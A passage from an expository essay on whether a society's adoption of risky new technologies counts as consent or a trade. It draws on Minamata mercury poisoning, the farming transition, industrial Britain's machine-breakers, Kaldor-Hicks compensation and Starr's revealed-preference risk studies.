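# Consent to Technologies Whose Consequences Are Not Yet Understood

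## What consent does and what makes an exchange a trade

Consent to technologies whose consequences nobody yet understands is a problem in moral and political philosophy. In medicine, a doctor must explain a treatment that may harm a patient, and the patient can then agree or refuse. No comparable rule covers a technology that changes how a whole society lives. People have usually taken up such technologies, or found themselves living among them, before anyone knew what the effects would be. Farming and factory industry raised this problem, and so do nuclear power, gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through a wild population) and advanced artificial intelligence. People often describe these changes as trades, in which a society accepts dangers in return for benefits. Whether they are right depends on what consent is and what makes an exchange a trade.

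### A town and its chemical plant

A carbide factory opened in 1908 in Minamata, a coastal town in south-west Japan, and soon became part of Chisso, a chemical company. From 1932 the factory used mercury as a catalyst to make acetaldehyde, an ingredient of many other chemicals, and its waste water carried methylmercury into the sea, where fish absorbed it. People who ate the fish developed a disease of the nervous system, which a hospital doctor reported to the authorities in May 1956. According to the European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, the factory had released 488 tonnes of mercury by 1968, and Japan had officially recognised 2,273 patients by September 2011. Tens of thousands more people have the symptoms but have not been officially recognised as patients.

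The city had also grown because of the factory, from 20,000 people in 1921 to 50,000 in 1956. By 1960 Chisso employed roughly one worker in five, and it paid half the local taxes and ran a hospital.

The developers, those who build a technology, were Chisso's engineers and managers. One of them, Hikoshichi Hashimoto, devised the acetaldehyde process, then managed the factory, and later served four terms as mayor. Adopters choose to use a technology. The clearest example is Showa Denko, another company, whose similar factory caused a second outbreak at Niigata in 1965. In a looser sense, the people of Minamata who took what the plant paid and wanted the plant to stay were also adopters. Bystanders bear the effects of a technology they did not choose. Here they were above all the fishing families, who ate from the bay every day.

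One person can hold both roles. In November 1959, after fishermen had stormed the plant to demand an end to the discharge, some fifty representatives of 28 local organisations, including the city assembly, the chamber of commerce, the farm cooperatives and the labour unions, asked the prefectural governor not to stop the discharge. Takamine (2022), in *A Social History of Minamata Disease*, adds that some people who had the disease themselves sided with the petitioners. It is therefore safer to apply the labels to each effect separately, since the same person may be an adopter when the effect is wages and a bystander when it is mercury.

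### What consent does

To consent is to permit what would otherwise wrong you. A patient's permission, for example, makes a surgeon's cut treatment rather than battery. Philosophers call this the "moral magic" of consent, after an article by Heidi Hurd, because the permission changes only the moral standing of the act.

Only the person whom an act would otherwise wrong can consent to it, so a neighbour's permission is not enough. Consent also covers an act only under a certain description, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* includes this limit in its definition. This second limit matters a great deal for new technologies. If a resident of Minamata had agreed to factory waste in the bay, she would not thereby have agreed to methylmercury in her food, even though the waste led directly to it.

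People can consent to unwise acts, and their refusals can be valid even when unwise. A Jehovah's Witness of sound mind may refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life. Medical practice even protects some refusals based on a misunderstanding. If a patient has the facts wrong about a safe and useful operation and there is no time to correct him, his doctors still may not force it on him. Valid consent therefore requires more understanding than valid refusal. People may know enough about a factory to refuse what it does to them, but too little to consent to it.

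Valid consent in medicine usually requires five things. The first is capacity, the ability to make the decision. If the patient lacks it, as a small child or an unconscious person does, someone else decides for her. The second is disclosure by the doctor. Courts have used three standards for how much a doctor must tell: what the profession customarily tells, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know given her own values. The third is the patient's understanding, which disclosure does not guarantee. Even after a plain explanation, volunteers in drug trials tend to overestimate how much the trial will help them and underestimate the risks. How much patients must understand for their consent to be valid is disputed. Fourth, the consent must be voluntary, which rules out coercion, roughly a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless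 she agrees. The fifth is the act of consenting, such as signing a form or holding out an arm for an injection.

The case for informed consent at Minamata in 1959 fails on disclosure alone. Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the company hospital, had been feeding acetaldehyde waste water to cat number 400 in his experiments, and on 7 October it showed symptoms of the disease. Chisso kept the result secret and stopped the experiments. The petition to the governor followed a month later. Takamine asks which of the townspeople would have signed had they known about the cat. Perhaps some would have, since half the city's revenue was at stake, but the petition was not informed agreement to what the plant was doing.

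The medical model of consent is hard to apply to factories. It was developed for one patient deciding about one body, for a purpose, health, that hardly anyone questions. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, argues that technology differs from medicine in more than scale. Technology has many aims, and people disagree about them. Opponents of the masts for third-generation mobile phones, for example, objected that the new network served only luxury and games. Doctors also test a drug under controlled conditions and give it to selected patients, while most products enter society without such controls. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than medical consent, because people will want a say on the purpose as well as the danger, but that each individual should have less power to decide the matter alone.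 The second half of that conclusion gives up much of what makes medical consent valuable, which is that a patient's refusal is final.

### The conditions for a trade

A person can consent without trading anything, as a blood donor does. A trade needs consent on both sides and some further conditions. In the economic literature, Guzman and Munger (2013) give a strict version of these conditions in *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange*, where they coin "euvoluntary" to mean truly voluntary. The parties must own what they exchange and be able to transfer it. There must be no fraud and no compulsion such as addiction. The exchange must not impose costs on third parties without their express consent. Neither side may threaten the other, and neither may be so desperate that it is at the other's mercy.

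An exchange involving a technology is a trade if it meets four conditions: each party gives up something of its own, the people who give something up are the ones who receive something in return, each party roughly knows the terms, and each could refuse.

The first two tend to fail together. The petitioners of 1959 wanted to keep their livelihoods, but keeping them meant a poisoned bay, which hurt fishing families most. The yearly catch fell from an average of about 459 tonnes in 1950–1953 to under 96 tonnes in 1956. The benefits reached far beyond the bay. By 1959 the plant made 85 per cent of Japan's octanol, a plastics ingredient the country had previously imported, and trade ministry officials were warning their colleagues that economic growth depended on keeping Chisso open.

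Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes the same pattern with an imaginary Swedish factory. The economic gain to all Swedes exceeds the total harm to health, but the neighbours bear all of the harm and get a much smaller share of the gain. Under standard risk-benefit analysis, the factory is acceptable because only the totals count. That may be a good reason to build it, but it does not make the arrangement a trade, because the neighbours did not sell anything.

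The third condition requires rough knowledge of the terms at the time of the exchange. Munger's fuller list, in *What limits should be placed on the ability of individuals*, an essay for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), also requires that neither party regret the exchange, in the sense that each must get at least as much value as it expected. This is an ex post test, based on what actually happens, whereas rough knowledge is an ex ante test, based on people's prospects beforehand. The ex post test seems too strong as a definition of trade. A farmer who buys seed and loses the crop to hail has still made a trade. Under Munger's test, nobody could say that people had traded for a new technology until all its effects were known. Munger's conditions are strict because he wants to identify exchanges that no outsider has any business interfering with, and he acknowledges in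 another AIER essay that it is less clear what follows when an exchange does not meet them.

Writers disagree about how much freedom the last condition requires. Guzman and Munger hold that a man who buys water because he will otherwise die of thirst is coerced by his circumstances, so the sale is voluntary only in the ordinary sense. This view seems to imply that a very sick person is also coerced when her only alternative to death is an unpleasant drug, yet her doctor may surely give it to her. One reply is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly reduces a person's options, as a robber's does but a doctor's does not. The two views lead to much the same conclusion about Minamata, because the fishermen were poor and could not stop fishing, and the company that offered them money had also destroyed their catch.

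Two agreements in the town's history look most like trades. In one of them, the fishing cooperative took 1,500 yen from Chisso in 1926 and promised never to complain again. The cooperative gave up something of its own and was paid for it. But acetaldehyde production didn't start until six years later, so the fishermen had promised not to complain about a poison that the factory was not yet making. As far as the record shows, turning down the money would not have stopped the waste either.

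At the end of 1959 the patients signed a similar contract for "sympathy money": 100,000 yen a year for an adult, 30,000 for a child and a single payment of 300,000 for a death. In return they gave up any further claim, even if Chisso's waste later turned out to be the cause. By then Chisso had known about cat 400 for more than two months. In 1973 a court ruled the contract invalid as a breach of the common good.

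Someone who describes the arrival of a technology as a trade rather than a matter of consent is choosing a weaker standard, perhaps without meaning to, because the law requires less for a trade than for medical consent. A seller usually has no duty to disclose everything relevant or to check that the buyer has understood it, and the buyer cannot withdraw after signing, whereas a patient can withdraw halfway through treatment.

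### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Rough knowledge of the terms can be more or less complete. In decision theory, people choose under *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as with a bet on a fair die. Hansson thinks dice and coins are nearly the only pure examples. People choose under *uncertainty* when they know what might happen but have no reliable probabilities. In September 1957, Japan's health ministry recommended continued warnings against eating fish from part of Minamata Bay because it might cause the disease. A family that heard the warning knew of the danger but not its probability.

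*Ignorance* means that an outcome has not occurred to anyone. Doctors in the 1950s believed that the placenta shielded an unborn child from poisons, so nobody considered the danger to the child when women in the fishing villages ate fish during pregnancy. In 1961 one mother told the physician Masazumi Harada that her younger son, born disabled, had absorbed the mercury she ate. Harada dismissed this as an amateur's fancy. She was right, and in December 1962 the authorities recognised the first 17 cases of the disease contracted in the womb.

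Whether something counts as risk, uncertainty or ignorance depends on who is judging it. Hansson points out that when experts state a probability, a layperson still has to allow for the chance that the experts are wrong, so what is risk to the expert may be uncertainty to everyone else. What looks like ignorance may also be the result of concealment. The townspeople did not know about cat 400, but Chisso did and could have told them. By contrast, nobody could have told mothers in the early 1950s that the poison crossed the placenta, because nobody yet knew.

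### Kinds of consent, and authorisation

Everything so far concerns *actual* consent, which a person does give, usually in words or in writing. *Tacit* consent is also actual consent, but other people infer it from conduct. A patient who silently holds out an arm to the nurse consents tacitly, and the inference is sound because both of them know what the gesture means. Where no such convention exists, silence doesn't show consent. People in Minamata went on living by the bay and eating from it, but there was no shared understanding that doing so gave permission.

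*Hypothetical* consent is the agreement people would give under stated conditions, whether or not anyone asked them. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious stranger. Theorists of the social contract rely on it for whole societies, partly because requiring actual consent would give every person a veto. Hansson doubts that it is an adequate basis, because people follow different rules when they choose under risk and uncertainty, some cautious and some bold, and no one has shown which arrangements all of them would accept. A simpler objection is that consent is an act, and in the hypothetical case nobody has performed it, so there is only an argument that people would have had good reason to agree. Such an argument can be strong, but it can also be used to discredit what people actually said, as in Takamine's question about the petitioners.

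Consent of any kind comes from individuals. *Authorisation* is permission that a body gives on behalf of a group it is entitled to decide for, and it binds members who disagree. For example, when a government changes the traffic rules, it affects how many people die on the roads, but hardly anyone thinks it must first get each driver's consent. Much of what people loosely call a society's consent to a technology is authorisation, or an attempt at it.

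A body's attempt to consent for others can fail because it may lack the authority to decide the matter. The chamber of commerce could speak for its members but had no authority to permit harm to fishing families. The city assembly had a better claim to speak for the city, though it is doubtful that a majority's right to govern includes a right to poison a minority. Official inaction is also not the same as permission. In 1957 the health ministry declined to apply the food safety law to the bay's fish, saying there was no clear evidence that all of them were poisonous. In 2004 Japan's Supreme Court held that the national and prefectural governments should have restricted the discharge by the end of 1959.

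Minamata is an easy case in one respect, because the developer had the decisive evidence by October 1959 and much of the wrong lay in hiding it. With many technologies the developers do not know the consequences either, and honesty alone will not settle three questions. Can a change that reaches a whole society be a trade when the people who gain from it are so often not the people it harms? What is left of consent when nobody has thought of the effects? When a small group builds the technology, who decides for everyone else, and by what right?

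## Farming and factories: changes made of many choices that nobody chose as a whole

At Minamata one company knew the decisive facts and could have shared them, but nobody could have done so when people moved from foraging to farming. Populations in several parts of the world took up farming independently, the first roughly 12,000 years ago. Where they domesticated their own plants, the change took hundreds or thousands of years. People still describe it as a bargain in which humanity accepted harder work and worse health in return for more food, more people and eventually cities. Diamond (1987) wrote in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* that farming was in many ways a catastrophe, and that disease, despotism and gross inequality came with it.

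Like "trade", the word "mistake" is a problem because it implies that somebody decided. The closest thing to a decision was each generation's choice among the options it had, which economists have modelled in some detail.

### How a better technique could leave people poorer

*The Neolithic Revolution from a price-theoretic perspective* (Guzmán and Weisdorf, 2008) models a tribe of N adults who share a fixed amount of land. Each adult wants food, leisure and children. An hour's work produces A/N units of food, where A is the productivity of the technique, so a family with T hours available has a potential income of AT/N. A child eats k units of food but also does work worth e hours of an adult's time, so the net cost of a child, in food, is k − eA/N. Parents spend a fixed share s of their income on children. Before farming, each adult raises r children, just enough to replace the adults who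 die.

Farming then raises both A and e. The rise in e matters more, and the anthropology that Guzmán and Weisdorf cite suggests it was large. Young people among the !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, did not work until they married, at about 20 for men and between 15 and 20 for women. The children of Gambian farmers worked the land from age ten.

The generation that discovers farming is better off. Its numbers have not changed yet, so each family has the same share of the land and a better way of using it. The family eats more and can afford more children. The next generation is therefore larger, and each family's share of the land is smaller. Income falls from one generation to the next, and children become more expensive again because their work yields less. Growth stops when adults are once more raising only r children each. At that point a family's income is

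I = krT / (sT + er)

and A has dropped out of the formula. In the long run a more productive technique makes the tribe bigger and no richer. The work of children, e, is still there, and the higher it is, the lower the income. Parents whose children earn part of their keep go on having more than r of them until poverty stops them, and it takes deeper poverty than the foragers knew.

The tribe cannot then solve the problem by going back to foraging. At any given population, a family gets more food by farming, so the impoverished farmers would be even poorer if they stopped.

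A simpler formula makes the sequence easier to see. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Guzmán and Weisdorf. Suppose income per head is A divided by the square root of the population.

| Stage | A | Population | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 10 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Farming, first generation | 15 | 100 | 1.50 |
| Farming, after population growth | 15 | about 352 | 0.80 |
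| Return to foraging | 10 | about 352 | 0.53 |

If farming had raised only A, the population would have stopped growing at 225 people, when income had returned to 1. Because farming also made children cheaper to raise, the population keeps growing until income falls to 0.8.

Each generation in the table compares two rows. The first farmers choose 1.5 over 1, and their distant descendants choose 0.8 over 0.53. Both choices are sensible. But nobody gets to choose between 1 and 0.8, which is the comparison people make when they ask whether farming was a good trade.

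Guzmán and Weisdorf point out that pre-modern peoples controlled their fertility through prolonged breastfeeding, infanticide and other means. But when the tribe has 300 members, one fewer birth raises everyone's income by less than 0.2 per cent, while the couple who forgo the child bear the whole loss. Weisdorf (2008), in *Why did the First Farmers Toil?*, compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if all had chosen otherwise.

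The first farmers would also have found it hard to notice what was happening. Robson, in *A bioeconomic view of the Neolithic transition to agriculture*, reports an estimate, based on the ages of skeletons in Neolithic graveyards, that populations grew by about 1 per cent a year after the transition. At that rate, the tribe in the illustration would take some eighty years to use up its gains, and the first farmers would be dead before their great-grandchildren fell below the old standard of living. The first farmers knew roughly what a field would yield, but they were ignorant, in the strict sense, of the later consequences, because nobody had any reason to think of them.

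### What the skeletons show

The model is meant to explain why early farmers worked longer and were less well nourished than foragers. The figures for working hours come from peoples anthropologists observed in the twentieth century. In one survey that Guzmán and Weisdorf cite, foragers worked less than six hours a day, people who tended gardens worked about seven, and intensive farmers worked nine. Living foragers may be a poor guide to prehistoric ones, who had better land to choose from.

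The evidence on nutrition comes mostly from height, because hunger and disease in childhood can stunt growth. Guzmán and Weisdorf rely on a 1975 study of skeletons from the eastern Mediterranean, in which average height fell from 177 to 165 centimetres among men and from 165 to 152 among women. But Robson describes the sample as small, and he dates the comparison from 30,000 BC to 5000 BC, a period long enough that changes other than farming may have contributed to the decline.

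Most later studies have also found that height fell. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, cite a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses from several continents, but also list places where height held steady or rose. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, examined 407 skeletons from central and south-east Europe and reported impaired growth among early farmers, followed by a recovery that took 6,000 years.

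The largest recent study makes it harder to blame farming for smaller bodies. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) estimates the height of 3,507 people from 366 sites in seven regions. In most of the regions, bodies had begun to shrink before farming arrived. In the Levant, where farming began earliest, men's height declined from about 20,000 to 9,000 years ago and then levelled off, while women's hardly changed. Height in China was broadly stable for most of the period. In central and northern Europe people grew taller after farming came, possibly because they drank milk, whereas in South Asia they became shorter over the whole period. Stock and colleagues conclude that reliance on domesticated plants and animals cannot by itself explain these trends. They also warn that early skeletons come mainly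 from Europe and south-west Asia and that they could not separate the effects of diet from those of migration.

Migration seriously complicates the evidence from height in Europe, where farming spread largely because farmers moved in. If the newcomers were genetically shorter than the foragers, average height would fall even if nobody was worse fed. The ancient DNA in *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* suggests the newcomers were genetically shorter, since European hunter-gatherers had genes for tallness and genetically predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived.

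Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to remove this effect. They predicted the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans from their DNA and compared the predictions with heights estimated from their bones. Relative to these predictions, farmers of the Neolithic, the first farming period, were 3.82 centimetres shorter than earlier people. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4 per cent of the time. After the researchers also allowed for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres and that probability rose to 12 per cent, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard. Few people in the sample had lived before farming. In the version of the paper posted in 2021, they made up 24 of 160 people, and the genetic scores accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation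 in height.

Bones are also ambiguous evidence of disease. Early farmers' skeletons have more lesions than foragers' do, but this may not mean that farmers were sicker, because lesions take time to form and a person who dies quickly of an infection leaves a skeleton without them. James Wood and colleagues raised this objection in 1992. Robson reports it and replies that denser settlement would be expected to spread infections anyway.

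Early European farmers were probably a few centimetres shorter than they would have been on a better diet or with less disease. The evidence no longer supports the claim that farming made people worldwide shorter by ten centimetres or more. That weakens Diamond's case that farming was a disaster, but it does not support the claim that farming was a trade, which depends on who gave up what and whether they could refuse.

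### The case that foragers made a good bargain

Matranga argues in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* that the decisive step toward farming came when foragers settled down to store food. Changes in the Earth's orbit had made the seasons more extreme, so nomads ate well for part of the year and went hungry for the rest. Those who settled "traded a risky but abundant lifestyle for a more stable but less prosperous one".

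In Matranga's model, a band can use a hill and a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. The valley provides nothing in July and 1 − σ + γ in December, so γ is what the band gains by moving there for the winter. If the band settles on the hill and stores its surplus, it eats 1 unit in each season. Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 0.8 and γ is 0.3. Nomads then eat 1.8 in summer and 0.5 in winter, a total of 2.3, while settlers eat 2, or 13 per cent less. Matranga assumes that an extra meal matters more to hungry people than to full ones, and on his measure, with γ at 0.3, the band is better off settled whenever σ is above about 0.72.

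This version meets the conditions for a trade much better than the story of the growing tribe does. The same people who give up the valley stop going hungry. Seasons are predictable, so they know roughly what they are getting, and at first they can go back to wandering if they dislike it.

Some of the evidence is good. Across the world, places where the gap between summer and winter temperatures was 8°C wider adopted farming about 1,500 years earlier, by Matranga's preferred estimate. The Natufians, who lived in the Middle East before farming, became shorter when they settled and began storing food, before cereals became their staple. Matranga also uses Harris lines, marks that form inside a child's bones when growth resumes after starvation. They became markedly less common in five of the seven pairs of populations for which he has counts from before and after the transition. Foragers in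 the central Ohio Valley were 165 centimetres tall on average and had an average of 11 lines each. Their farming successors were about three centimetres shorter but averaged only four lines.

Robson draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence, interrupted growth in bones and teeth. He thinks farming did not steady the food supply, because crop failures may have been worse than anything foragers faced. Both may be partly right. Stored grain can feed a family through each winter but may not last through two failed harvests, and Matranga's model leaves out variation between years. If so, foragers who settled exchanged a regular hungry season for an occasional famine. They could have known that settling would end the hungry season, but they could only have guessed at the famines.

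Even if settling was a good choice for those who made it, the balance of gains and losses later changed. In the longer version of Matranga's model, a steady diet raises fertility, and the population grows until average consumption falls to the lowest level at which a population can maintain itself. Settlers still benefit from reliable food, but part of their loss comes from population growth that nobody agreed to.

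Another defence is that parents wanted more children and got them. Luis Locay, whose work Guzmán and Weisdorf discuss, argued in 1989 that people had more options once children took fewer resources to raise. If parents then chose larger families over food and leisure, they must have preferred them. Robson explains this preference through evolution. Natural selection would have favoured parents who weighed the number of their children against how much food and care each one got, and farming shifted the balance towards number. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* offers a related explanation for the small bodies of early Mediterranean farmers, whose energy may have gone into having children instead of growing.

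The argument works for the first few generations but fails for later ones, at least in Guzmán and Weisdorf's model, because population growth eventually stops. Each adult then raises the same number of surviving children as the foragers did, but with less food and nothing to make up for it. Locay avoided this result by holding the population constant. In Robson's model, later parents have more births than foragers, but only because more of their children die.

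The preference also belonged to the parents. Children who went to work at ten had no say in it, and *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* confirms that children in farming societies generally start work earlier than the children of foragers. Later farmers were not parties to a trade either, whatever the living owe to people not yet born. That is a hard question, and one possible reply is that most later farmers have nothing to complain of because they would never have existed without farming.

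### The neighbours who did not farm

The models discussed so far cover a single tribe and leave out neighboring foragers. In Britain, according to Stock and colleagues, farmers from the continent appear to have replaced the foragers who already lived there. Those foragers had no part in the choice to farm, whatever the farmers gained from it.

Other foragers may have taken up farming to protect themselves, according to a theory by Paul Seabright and Robert Rowthorn that Collins summarises in *Warfare and the transition to agriculture*. Early farmers had to guard their stores, and their means of defence also made it easier to rob their neighbours. A band that went on foraging would face more theft, so it had reason to farm and arm itself as well. Once everyone had done so, there was little left to steal, and everyone had the burden of farming and defence. Collins doubts the theory is needed,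 since farmers would have displaced the foragers anyway just by having more children. On either account, foragers became less free to refuse farming as other people accepted it.

Nobody knows whether any bands refused to farm at first. Weisdorf reasons that hunger could not have driven people to farm unless farming was already worthwhile, so if need finally made them start, they must have turned down an earlier chance. He thinks it more likely that opportunity drew them in. If any bands did refuse, refusing did not protect them for long.

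### Machines and wages in industrial Britain

The people who lost out from the shift to farming were mostly unborn or left no record of what they thought, but many of those who lost out in early industrial Britain were adults who said plainly that they objected.

Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), estimates that output per worker grew 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) grew about 12 per cent. Most of the gain went to the owners of capital. After 1840 wages caught up. Historians dispute the size of the gap, and Gregory Clark's figures show wages rising sooner. Some trades also did much worse than the average. A handloom weaver in Bolton earned 33 shillings a week in 1795, 14 in 1815 and under 6 by the early 1830s, according to Eric Hobsbawm's *The Age of Revolution* (1962). Prices also fell after 1815, but much more slowly.

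Workers protested against machines long before the Luddites began breaking them in 1811. In 1786 the woollen workers of Leeds published a petition against scribbling machines, which prepared wool for spinning. They calculated that each machine put twelve men out of work and that about four thousand men in the district had already lost their livelihoods. In Nottinghamshire the Luddites smashed stocking frames, knitting machines that had existed for two centuries. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods or cut rates of pay, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid properly. In Yorkshire the croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men, three of them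 for murdering a mill owner.

Many of the transactions behind this change were good trades. A mill owner bought a shearing frame from its maker, and customers bought cheaper cloth. A family that took work in a mill also made a trade in the ordinary sense, though Guzman and Munger's stricter test would exclude those who had no other way to eat. The croppers lost their livelihood because of the frame, though they had no part in its sale.

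It is not obvious that anyone needed the croppers' consent. When a shopkeeper loses customers to a cheaper rival, few people think the rival has wronged him. If the croppers had no right to their customers, the mill owners did not need their permission. The croppers thought they did have a right, and some laws supported their claim. A statute of 1551 prohibited gig mills, machines that did part of their work, and other old laws protected apprenticed trades. Parliament suspended the laws on the woollen trade from 1803 and repealed them in 1809. The repeal was a kind of authorisation, but hardly any of the workers could vote for the Parliament that passed it, and the Combination Acts prevented them from bargaining together over what came next.

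### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Economists have a standard way of defending changes like this one, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in separate articles in 1939. On Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. On Hicks's version, it is an improvement if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up.

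Suppose a shearing frame is worth £100 a year to its owner and his customers, and costs the croppers £60 a year in wages. The winners could pay the croppers £60 and keep £40, so the frame passes Kaldor's test. It also passes Hicks's, because the croppers could offer at most £60 to stop it, less than the £100 the winners would give up. Neither test requires anyone to pay. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept the price of grain high for the benefit of landlords. He held that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

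Britain's industrialisation very likely passes this test, given how much output grew. That is a reason to welcome it, just as the totals were a reason to build Hansson's imaginary factory. But if the winners could compensate the losers and do not, the losers have suffered a loss rather than made a trade. The figure of £60 also covers only the wages the croppers stood to lose, and a cropper might well have refused to give up his craft and his standing for that sum. A poor man can offer very little to keep what he has, but he may ask a great deal to part with it, and only the amount he would ask bears on his consent.

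The croppers' side suggested payment. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), describes proposals to introduce the machines gradually while displaced men found other work, or to tax machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard and use the money to support the unemployed. Nobody adopted these proposals, but if employers and croppers had agreed on such a scheme, the arrival of the shearing frame would have looked much more like a trade.

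The later rise in wages did not make up for this, because it went largely to the children and grandchildren of the people who had lost, and to many who had no connection with them. With farming, early generations gained and later ones lost. In both cases the gain and the loss fell on different people, so adding them together treats two separate events as an exchange. A total can also mislead when the population grows. In the illustration of the growing tribe, total income rises from 100 to about 281 while each person becomes a fifth poorer.

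### Why the trades do not add up

When Matranga's settlers gave up the valley, they made a trade-off, a choice between two things they could not have together. Strictly speaking, it was not a trade, because a trade needs a second party and they gave the valley to no one. The difference hardly matters as long as the people who choose also bear the losses. When the losses fall on others, calling the choice a trade suggests that those others agreed to it.

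Later, people made many real trades in grain, pots, looms and labour. They knew roughly what they were getting, and many could have refused. But people consent to an act only under a particular description, and these people agreed to a sack of seed or a week's wages. The land became crowded and weavers' earnings collapsed because of everyone's agreements together, though none of the agreements included those outcomes. A farmer who planted one more field was not agreeing that his great-grandchildren should live worse than his grandparents had.

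No one could refuse the change as a whole, either. A family could turn down farming, but other people would still farm, and the more of them there were, the worse the alternative to farming became (an early case of lock-in). A cropper could refuse to work a shearing frame and still lose his job to one. The whole change would have been a trade only if someone had offered it on stated terms to people who could decline. Unlike the first farmers, Britain's woollen workers had a Parliament that could have set terms, and they petitioned it for years.

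## Whether using a technology counts as accepting its risks

The woollen workers who petitioned against machines refused them explicitly, but most people who meet a new technology say nothing about it and either use it or don't. Cars, electric light and mobile phones spread because millions of people paid for them, and it is natural to think that these buyers accepted the dangers as well. If so, nobody needs to ask the public for its consent, because people already gave it by buying.

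### The case for reading consent from use

A buyer knows her own needs better than an official or an expert does. She also has more reason to study her choice than a voter does, because she pays for the car she buys and bears much of the danger herself, while a single vote takes little effort and almost never changes the result. If she comes to dislike the car, she can sell it. What she buys may also be better evidence of what she wants than what she says, since people often say in surveys that they disapprove of things they keep buying. Economists call the preferences they infer from such choices *revealed preferences*.

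Danger does not obviously weaken the argument that using a technology counts as accepting its risks. The Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price* holds that most people dislike the risk of injury or death but consciously take it for the benefits. By its figures, guards and watchmen ran fourteen times the fishermen's risk of a fatal accident, and logging and stevedoring were four to five times as dangerous as the average manufacturing job, yet people took these jobs. Telling a logger who knows his trade that he has not really accepted its dangers treats him as if he did not know his own mind.

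### Starr's attempt to measure what people accept

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, turned this reasoning into a method in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He proposed using the dangers people already lived with to determine how much danger a country should allow from a large new technology such as nuclear power. Otway and Cohen quote his two assumptions in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). He assumed that national accident records show a consistent pattern in the deaths a public tolerates, and that the preferences behind this pattern last long enough to predict what the public will tolerate next.

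Starr compared deaths with benefits measured in money. He began with miners, comparing accident rates with wages, then turned to a handful of activities across American society. He divided these into voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, and involuntary ones, such as living with electric power. He measured the benefit of a voluntary activity by what people spent on it, and that of an involuntary one by what it added to their incomes.

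He found that the risk people accept, R, rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, B:

R ∝ B³

By Starr's reckoning, an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. For the same benefit, people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Starr also noticed that the risk of travelling by car had settled a little below the ordinary risk of dying from disease, and he suggested that people judge other dangers by comparing them with disease. Applying his method to nuclear power, he calculated that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and he treated that figure as a standard for nuclear plants to meet.

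Otway and Cohen repeated the calculations with Starr's own data and could not reproduce his cubic relationship. For the voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. The involuntary group had only four members (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards), and Starr had placed natural hazards on the graph arbitrarily because they have no benefit. Without them, the best fit to the remaining three points was a power of about six. The two fitted curves cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks is not constant. The cubic relationship for miners also disappeared when Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour, the pay a miner would get for a safe job. The remaining pay rose in a straight line with danger. Larger coal mines also tended to pay more than small ones, although they had fewer accidents.

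The benefits were just as uncertain as the curves. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how far the economy would shrink without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the total output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries was only about $100 per person. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold change in benefit means a thousandfold change in acceptable risk. For electricity, the choice between these two reasonable methods is therefore enough to create or remove the entire gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

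None of this refutes the idea that people tolerate more danger when they choose it, which Otway and Cohen thought likely. Starr had also hedged his results more carefully than many who cited them. But his method has a weakness that better data would not fix. Consent depends on how dangerous people believed an activity was, and accident records show only how many people died. They also don't show why people took part. As car travel became safer, Americans' use of it grew about sevenfold, but their disposable incomes also grew about fourfold, and many may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

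Starr also put driving and flying in the involuntary group. People pay for cars and airline tickets, so the argument from use would count both activities as fully voluntary. Even Starr, in the best-known attempt to infer acceptance from behaviour, did not treat a purchase as proof of a free choice.

### Asking people what they accept

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues directly asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, about each of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with nearly the same wording, and they describe its tasks in detail in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

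Each participant judged either the total benefit of every item to society or its total risk of death, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scoring the others in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as much. All participants then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer or riskier it could be. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where the drawbacks of making the item safer would outweigh the benefits, which kept people from simply asking for no risk. Finally, participants rated each item on nine seven-point scales, including how voluntary the risk was, how new it was, how well science understood it and how much people dreaded it.

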